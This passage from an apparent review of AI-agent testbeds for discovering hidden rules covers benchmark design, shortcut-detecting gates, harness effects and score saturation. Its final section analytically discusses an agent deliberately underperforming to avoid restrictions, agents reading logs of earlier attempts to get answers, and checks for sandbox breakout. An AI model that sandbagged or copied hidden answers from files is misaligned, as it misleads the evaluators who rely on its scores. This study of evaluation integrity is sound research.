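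Some puzzles are so famous that a model could know a particular instance regardless of the key. Lorup excludes these, including the puzzle of finding one odd coin among twelve. A private key also doesn't stop a model from learning a general procedure for a family of tasks. That procedure may be the skill the designer wants, or it may fail on anything new.

Designers can mark the files they do publish with a canary string, a run of characters that appears nowhere else. AI developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. All the files that Lorup distributes have one. The marker works only if developers look for it, and only on copies that still include it. A blog post that explains the answers in its author's own words would stay in the training data.

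### When a fixed routine is enough

None of these remedies prevents an agent from succeeding by brute force. If tests take little effort and there are few possibilities, a routine that tries them all in order will find the right answer, even in a world that appears in no model's training data.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem with IVRE, a testbed they introduced in *Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2023). IVRE is based on a toy that psychologists use to study how children learn about causes. A machine lights up if at least one of the objects on it is "active". One to four of the nine objects are active, and the agent has to find out which. It first sees four random combinations of objects and whether each turned on the machine, and then chooses its own combinations. The agent has at most ten steps, which probably include the four opening combinations, since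 ten further tests would be enough to try every object separately.

The simplest script puts one untested object on the machine at a time, notes whether the machine lights up, and infers nothing about the other objects. A second script also tests objects singly, but it works out which sets of active objects fit all the results so far and tests the object whose status is most uncertain. A third makes the same inferences but chooses its tests at random. The researchers also tried all three in a smaller version with seven objects, at most three of them active.

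| Script | Nine objects | Seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Single objects, no further reasoning | 44% | 95% |
| Single objects, reasoning from all the evidence | 84% | 100% |
| Random tests, reasoning from all the evidence | 34% | 55% |

Reasoning raises the success rate of single-object testing by 40 percentage points in the world with nine objects but by only five in the world with seven. An agent that scored 95% with seven objects might therefore be reasoning well or not at all. The same score with nine objects would be much better evidence of reasoning. The 54 people who tried the nine-object version solved 98% of their games.

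The number of possibilities and the number of tests determine how well a routine can do. In the easiest group-testing level of *Openhagen Worlds*, one of 32 samples is contaminated and the agent has five tests. From each test, the agent learns whether a group of samples includes the contaminated one. An agent that tests 16 samples, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, always finds the contaminated sample in five tests.

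An agent that tests five of the 32 samples, one at a time, has a 5 in 32 chance of finding the right one. Otherwise, it guesses from the remaining 27, which raises its overall chance of success to 6 in 32, or 19%. Lorup's scripted routine also scored 19% on this level. The table shows the chances for other sizes and budgets.

| Samples | Tests allowed | Halving | One at a time, then a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
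| 8 | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 16 | 4 | 100% | 31% |
| 32 | 5 | 100% | 19% |
| 64 | 6 | 100% | 11% |
| 32 | 15 | 100% | 50% |
| 32 | 31 | 100% | 100% |

With eight samples, the routine works half the time even when it is allowed only as many tests as halving needs. With 32 samples, it does badly when allowed five tests but matches halving when allowed 31. A designer therefore has to either limit the number of tests or build a world with far too many possibilities to try in order.

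### How Openhagen Worlds admits a level

Lorup makes this check a condition of using a level at all. Each difficulty level of each family goes through the same procedure.

1. **Hidden truth.** A program creates the system that the agent will investigate, such as a circuit with a faulty part.
2. **Published scoring rule.** On every turn, the agent sees its goal, the moves it can make, its remaining budget and everything that decides success, including how close a numerical answer must be. It can't fail because of an unstated requirement, as agents did in DiscoverPhysics when full marks depended on an arbitrary choice of words.
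3. **Exact verification.** A program compares the agent's answer with the hidden truth and awards 1 or 0. The program also discards instances that the permitted experiments can't settle.
4. **The gate.** Several scripts play 64 practice instances, using only the information that an agent would see. The level is admitted if their scores stay within set limits.

The gate sets three limits on success rates across 64 instances. The reference solver must succeed on at least 75% (48 instances), which shows that good reasoning is enough to solve the level. The strongest plausible policy that skips the reasoning may succeed on at most 25% (16 instances). This policy differs by family, but it might run tests in a fixed order. Each shortcut policy that the gate covers may succeed on at most 35% (22 instances). These are narrower habits, such as measuring only at the two ends of the permitted range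 or submitting an answer that was right for another instance.

An invented level shows how the gate works. Its lamp again lights when two particular switches are in the same position. The designer considers three versions:

- **Version A** has ten switches and allows six experiments. The program picks the pair at random.
- **Version B** has 20 switches and allows eight experiments. The program again picks the pair at random.
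- **Version C** is the same as B, except that a programming mistake always makes the last switch one of the pair.

A policy that skips the reasoning raises one switch at a time, starting with the first, and notes which ones darken the lamp. If it runs out of experiments, it guesses among the pairs that fit its results. A shortcut policy does the same but assumes that the last switch is one of the pair, so it looks only for the other one. The table shows how often each policy would succeed on average.

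| Version | Reference solver (at least 75%) | One switch at a time (at most 25%) | Assumes the last switch (at most 35%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 49% | 16% | Fails |
| B | 100% | 19% | 5% | Passes |
| C | 100% | 4% | 47% | Fails |

In version A, the routine tests the first six switches. Of the 45 possible pairs, 15 lie entirely within those six, and the routine always identifies them. Another 24 pairs include one of the six and one of the other four. For these, the routine finds one switch and has a one in four chance of guessing the other, which adds six successes on average. The last six pairs lie entirely within the four untested switches, and guessing among them adds one more on average. The expected total is 22 out of 45, or 49%.

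In version B, the same calculation gives 37 out of 190. The solver needs only two more experiments than in version A, because each well-chosen experiment roughly halves the number of pairs. But the routine leaves 12 switches untested instead of four.

Version C looks harder than B if you check only the general routine. The designer found this mistake only because they thought to include a policy that bets on the last switch. That policy finds 8 of the 19 possible partners and guesses among the other 11, so it succeeds 9 times in 19.

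With only 64 instances, chance also affects the result. In version B, the routine would exceed its limit about 10% of the time, causing the designer to reject a good level. A routine whose true success rate was 30% would stay within the limit about 23% of the time, causing the designer to accept a bad one. Lorup requires the harder levels to pass on two separate sets of 64, which would reduce the risk of accepting such a level to about 5% but would also reject more good levels. In a later audit on fresh instances, one level that had passed twice exceeded the limit of 16 successes by one.

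All 178 levels in the collection passed the gate. On the 92 levels of the main set, the reference solver succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. The policy that skips the reasoning succeeded at most 19% of the time, and the best shortcut at most 33%.

### Shortcuts that nobody wrote down

The gate can catch only the shortcuts that its builders thought of and scripted. If nobody had suspected the last switch in version C, the level would have passed. Lorup acknowledges this limitation. It also exempts one known shortcut, in the task with two nested controllers, from the gate, although that shortcut exceeds the 35% limit on some levels.

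The limits also offer little protection when an agent's own score is low, because a score of 15%, unlike one of 80%, is not far beyond what the scripted shortcuts can achieve. For example, after training, Lorup's small model usually answered questions about joint causes without intervening. Estimates made without intervening are close enough to count as correct on 7% to 16% of practice instances. That rate is well within the gate's limits but close to the model's own success rate on those questions, so the shortcut could account for many of its successes.

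Records of what agents did can expose such habits even if no script was written to detect them. Lorup suggests checking how an agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself, for example by using a successful attempt for training only if the agent ran the experiment that the question calls for. Xu and colleagues noticed that one of their trained agents solved some games immediately, without running any tests. They suspected that it had learned which answers were common in the training games.

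Huang and colleagues look for shortcuts in the answers themselves. In the half of their study that uses real data, each agent submits its law as a short program, and a language model inspects the code. It rejects programs that store the data in a table or use too many adjustable constants, because such programs can reproduce measurements without expressing any law. The check rejected 9.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers and 0.8% of GPT-6's.

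When a program can list the hypotheses, it can calculate how often an agent should have been right. Suppose an agent investigates 20 ten-switch lamps and each time stops experimenting while 13 pairs are still possible. If it then guesses, it should be right about 1.5 times. If it is right 12 times, it must have had information that its experiments didn't provide. It may have found a file with the answers, or the program may favour certain pairs without the designer having noticed. Designers can't tell from the calculation which of these happened, but they can detect that something is wrong without first guessing the shortcut.

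This works only if the listed hypotheses are equally likely. Most designers probably prefer simple rules, and an agent that also prefers them will beat the expected rate in those designers' worlds.

Another check is to change only the hidden rule. *ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) presents a simulated chemistry laboratory in which a researcher can alter one hidden law while keeping the task, instruments and instructions the same. The software records every operation, including failed ones, and can replay the whole sequence exactly. Qiu, Li and Wang made six pairs of worlds that differed only in one law, and confirmed that the altered law caused the differences in results. They haven't yet used the pairs to compare agents. If an agent's experiments gave different results in the two worlds but its answer stayed the same, it would clearly not be relying on its evidence.

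## Obstacles that grow with the agent and the world

A designer can grade an agent on the ten-switch lamp precisely, because a program can list all the lamp's possible rules and run each one at every setting. Scientists study more complicated systems, and a few changes that make the environment more realistic also make the list of rules enormous.

| Lamp | Possible rules | Settings |
|---|---|---|
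| Ten switches, two of which must match | 45 | 1,024 |
| Ten switches, any rule about three of them | up to 30,720 | 1,024 |
| Forty switches, any rule about five of them | up to 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹² |

Running every rule in the second row at every setting gives about 31 million results, which a computer can handle easily. The third row has too many rules for this. The designer can still mark an answer by asking the agent to name the five switches and say what the lamp does for each of their 32 combinations, but no program can list all the rival rules to check that the permitted experiments would eliminate them. If the bulb also flickers, warms up and wears out, even the true rule becomes hard to write down. Any useful explanation will then leave something out, and a grader has to decide which omissions are acceptable.

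In *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents work on 26 research problems in six fields, from neuroscience to plasma physics, and experiment mostly on simulators built for research. In one problem, an agent investigates how Antarctic ice shelves deform. Scientists have only partly solved these problems, so there is no complete answer key. Instead, the researchers and ten specialists wrote 306 yes-or-no questions about what a good explanation should establish, such as why ice deforms differently when compressed and when stretched. Two language models judge the answers and can run more experiments to check them.

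| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% |

The gap between people and agents on insight is probably smaller than it looks. The specialists took some of the questions from discoveries that human scientists had already made, and the human entry draws on everything a field has worked out so far, while each agent had four hours. This advantage doesn't affect the comparison between Fable and Astra, which predicted equally well but differed by 13 points on insight. But Astra's explanations broke a basic scientific assumption in 10 of the 26 problems, and Fable's did so in 15. Unlike in the lamp example, judging whether one agent understands more therefore depends on how much weight a grader gives to each kind of failure.

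*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the environments that developers build for agents. It finds established methods for checking that an environment works correctly, but much less research on measuring its variety, complexity or resemblance to reality.

### Who writes the worlds

Game designers made every game in ARC-AGI-3 by hand, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. Designing games by hand and having people try them is a good way to get varied, solvable worlds, but it takes a lot of work, and it produces new worlds only as long as designers keep making them.

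Language models can do part of that work. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 96 worlds this way. A person describes each world in ordinary language, and three language models turn the description into a working program. The hidden rules are algorithms, electronic circuits, mechanical systems, ciphers, puzzles and the strategies of opponents in games.

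1. The first model writes the program.
2. The second plays it from beginning to end, as an agent would, and the software keeps a log.
3. The third compares the log with the description. If the program crashed or behaved wrongly, this model rewrites it and the second model plays again. The loop ends when the third model finds nothing wrong.

Playing the world exposes mistakes that are easy to miss when reading code. In one physics world, the program used the wrong formula. In another, the description mentioned a "random" circuit, meaning one chosen at random and then kept fixed, but the program behaved randomly while the agent was studying it, so there was no fixed circuit to find. Descriptions also tend to omit what every human player would assume, for example that nobody can have a negative amount of money.

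Five of the more than 110 worlds the system produced were wrong, mostly ciphers and physical systems with complicated descriptions. An error rate below 5% is impressive, but it includes only the errors somebody noticed. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, a test with 20 random inputs will miss it 98% of the time. The third model may also misread an ambiguous description in the same way as the first. Writing by hand doesn't prevent errors either. People wrote the DiscoverPhysics marking scheme that had the wrong force law.

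The worlds that a language model can most easily build from a one-sentence description may well be ones it already knows. The hidden algorithms in this collection include bubble sort and the sieve of Eratosthenes, which appear in many textbooks. Yin and colleagues found that models often recognised such an algorithm after a few observations, and did worse on physical systems and ciphers that combined or altered familiar parts. Less familiar worlds need longer descriptions, and the programming errors occurred when descriptions were long. Better programming models should reduce those errors, and current models are much better than the ones in that study.

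A third approach is to write a program that generates worlds, as Lorup did for *Openhagen Worlds*. There, a reference solver has to solve each level before it is accepted. This catches more mistakes than a play-through does, because a solver that reasons correctly will usually fail if the world contradicts its stated rules. The drawback is that instances of one family, such as faulty circuits, resemble each other no matter how many the program generates, and a person still has to think of each family.

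### Longer investigations

A designer can also make a world harder by lengthening the investigation. Each step can still have a definite right answer, so this is one of the few ways to make the task more like real research without giving up exact grading.

*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 200 moves in one simulated world and 120 in each of three others, with 30 tasks per world. The table compares people with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest overall of more than 15 models from late 2025 or earlier.

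| What the agent does | What is hidden | People | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on every light in a network | How switching one light affects the others | 82% | 44% |
| Supplies a power grid | The cycles in wind and solar output | 25% | 30% |
| Gets a software project to run | Which versions of its parts work together | 78% | 66% |
| Trades shares | How market factors move prices | 93% profit | 68% profit |

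The researchers then told several models the hidden rules for the lights, and the strongest ones succeeded almost every time. So the main difficulty in that world was finding the rules, rather than planning or carrying out a long series of moves. For most models, extra moves after an initial period of exploration had made little difference.

The researchers read 47 of Gemini's failed runs, some of which had several faults. They found that it explored too little in 38, lost track of earlier evidence in 27, kept repeating failed moves in 13, and planned badly in only two. But the standard harness showed the model only its past moves and their results, without the reasoning behind them, and this may have caused some of the memory failures.

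Memory matters even more in the long campaigns of *Openhagen Worlds*. A campaign is a series of questions about one hidden system, such as an outbreak that spreads through a rack of samples. The agent has to commit to an answer at each stage, and one wrong answer fails the whole campaign. The stages share one budget of experiments, which is too small to investigate each stage from scratch, so the agent has to reuse what it learned earlier. In the eight-stage campaigns, old results also disappear from view, and the agent has a notebook for saving what it will need.

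Lorup tried GPT-6.1 Sol on 14 campaigns of each length.

| Stages | GPT-6.1 Sol | Reference solver |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Five | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Eight or slightly more | 8 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

Some decline is inevitable because more stages mean more chances to make a mistake, but the disappearing results are a more likely explanation. If the number of stages were the only reason, 8 successes out of 14 would correspond to about 93% accuracy at each of eight stages. A model with that accuracy would complete only about 70% of five-stage campaigns, and its chance of completing all 14 would be below 1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, completed 96% of five-stage campaigns about contaminated samples but only 6% of the eight-stage ones. Even the reference solver fails most of the eight-stage campaigns if it can't keep notes.

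Lorup later built campaigns with 12 to 20 stages. Sol completed none of the 16 campaigns about number triples, while the solver completed all 16. In each of its 32 failures in an early set of these long campaigns, Sol had used up its experiments, often to rediscover facts it had forgotten. Its notebook still had room in 29 of those failures. When Lorup instead made single questions harder by letting one or two test results be false, Sol still solved seven or eight out of eight.

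Most of these trials used only eight instances per level, and Sol had no trouble with some long campaigns, including those about rival mechanisms. But the general pattern also held in a larger trial, which simulated a drug project from the first laboratory assays to choosing a dose. Sol completed 6 of 32 campaigns and the solver completed 26.

It's less clear that these campaigns still measure reasoning from evidence to a rule. An agent may fail because it didn't write down an old reading, which a chemist would look up, even if it reasoned well about the reading at the time. Keeping good records is part of research, but it's a separate skill from reasoning, and ordinary software could largely take it over.

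### The model and its equipment

The software around a model (its harness) can change the score more than the choice of model does. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the clearest example. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses on semi-private games, with six reasoning settings.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
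| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Astra did better at its lowest setting in this harness than at its highest setting in the standard one, and each full run cost less. Astra could evidently work out a game in either harness, but in the standard one it often failed to retain what it had worked out.

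Both scores are useful, depending on the question. The standard harness is fairer for ranking models because it treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general intelligence should manage with plain notes. But the people who set the human baseline kept their train of thought between moves, so the provider's harness seems closer to the conditions they played under. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

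A limit on how much a model may write can have a similar effect. Lorup first ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with at most 16,384 tokens per call, or roughly 12,000 words, including its reasoning. The model solved 32 of 84 difficult instances. With the maximum reasoning setting and a limit of 393,216 tokens, it solved 57. Sol, which had no such limit, solved 71, and the reference solver solved 79. The two changes to DeepSeek's settings together removed about two-thirds of its apparent gap with Sol on these instances.

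Lorup changed the reasoning setting and the limit together, so their separate contributions are unknown. The limit certainly interfered, since DeepSeek reached it in 27% of its decisions on the difficult levels, and the harness then prompted it for an immediate answer. Runs that ended this way succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest. This gap overstates the limit's harm, because models also reason for longer on harder problems.

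With more room to think, DeepSeek rose from 2 to 7 out of 14 on the eight-stage campaigns, almost level with Sol's 8 but still far from the solver's 13. This suggests that both models struggle with long investigations, though each family had only one instance per level. A designer who had tested only the restricted version would have concluded that DeepSeek was much worse than Sol at these investigations.

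### Worlds that stop being hard

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. By September, Astra had nearly solved it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 100% with the provider's harness. The best entry in the year's public competition scored 72.56%. The winning entries are open source and can run offline, so the progress isn't confined to the largest companies' systems.

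The scoring rule makes this rise look a little more sudden than it was. The rule squares the ratio of human moves to agent moves, so an agent that goes from using ten times as many moves as a person to using the same number raises its score on a finished level from 1% to 100%. But in the provider's harness at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

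Leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. This surprised ARC Prize, which built the games and had expected that an AI that could finish them would still need much more exploration than a person. A measure of wasted moves is less informative if few agents understand a game but play it inefficiently.

The first two ARC-AGI collections, which are static puzzles, were also "effectively saturated" by the time the third appeared, according to The Decoder. In offline competition, which is more demanding, the top score on the second collection rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. ARC Prize planned for this by announcing yearly releases up to a fifth version, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). After Astra's results, it was still considering what the next version should test. Two candidates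 are open-ended innovation and an AI's ability to improve itself, neither of which has an obvious set of correct answers.

Designers with a generator can respond faster, though not always successfully. Sol solved all 45 of the basic instances it tried in Openhagen's discovery worlds and 71 of the 84 difficult ones. Much of the collection was therefore already easy for a strong model when Lorup published it. The trials with false test results showed that adding more hidden structure to single questions hardly made them more difficult. Long campaigns were more difficult, but partly because they tested memory. The basic levels are still useful for their original purpose of training and comparing small models.

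A model that solves ARC-AGI-3 may still fail to infer other hidden rules. Astra failed in many of the worlds in *Unsatz*, and missed most of the altered physical laws it hadn't been told to look for. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It concedes that its games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", have deterministic and closed-ended mechanics, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

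Those limits make the games much easier to investigate. In a deterministic game, a single wrong prediction refutes a theory, whereas a biologist who gets an odd reading has to consider whether the instrument, the sample or chance caused it. A closed-ended game also has a definite way to win, while a biologist's question may have no clear answer. But the same limits let ARC Prize grade every level exactly, and relaxing them would bring back the difficulties of *EurekaBench*.

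### Agents that recognise the test or reach outside it

Testbeds usually make it clear to agents that they are being tested. *Openhagen Worlds* displays its scoring rule on every turn, and Geng and colleagues tell their agents that another scientist will evaluate their findings. This openness is fair, since people taking an exam also know they are being tested, and it does no harm if the only aim is to find out what an agent can do at its best.

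Showing agents the scoring rule limits what we can infer from their scores about their behavior elsewhere. An agent that tests its ideas carefully when it can see a scoring rule might accept the first plausible explanation during ordinary work. The altered-physics study comes closest to testing this, because it gave agents no hint that there was anything to find. But it had no matching group of agents that got a hint, so it can't show how much a hint would have changed their behavior.

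An agent could also do badly on purpose, for example if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Its score would then be only a lower limit on its ability. Records of its experiments might not reveal that it had failed deliberately. Agents in the drug-discovery testbed often gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing decisive evidence, presumably through ordinary mistakes, and a deliberate failure could look the same.

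The published comparisons for ARC-AGI-3, OdysseyArena and *Openhagen Worlds* are between models, harnesses and budgets, so they do not show how much recognising a test changes the way an agent investigates. A direct measurement would present the same hidden rule once as a test and once as routine work, and compare the agent's experiments as well as its answers.

Agents that read files outside the simulated world are a more immediate problem, because exact grading does not protect against this. An agent that copies the hidden rule from a file will state it perfectly. Some of ARIA's agents tried to read the logs of earlier attempts.

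Two small pieces of evidence are more reassuring. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and execute code in a sandbox, an area meant to be closed off from the rest of the computer. Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and even small software libraries for particular games, and ARC Prize observed no attempt to break out. That observation appears in a single sentence in a footnote, which doesn't explain how anyone looked for such attempts. Lorup's evidence is more specific but concerns a less serious kind of misbehavior. He had turned off the features that let Sol delegate work to other agents, but the software still offered them. He searched the stored records of Sol's calls and found no sign that Sol had used them.

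The safest arrangement is to run the world on a separate computer that returns only the results of experiments, as Openhagen's online service does. This is easy for a lamp or a puzzle, where an agent needs nothing else, but harder for a problem in plasma physics, where a scientist would expect to read the literature and write programs. Geng and colleagues therefore let their agents search the web but blocked the original studies and sites that reproduce them. They acknowledge that a model may still have been trained on those studies.
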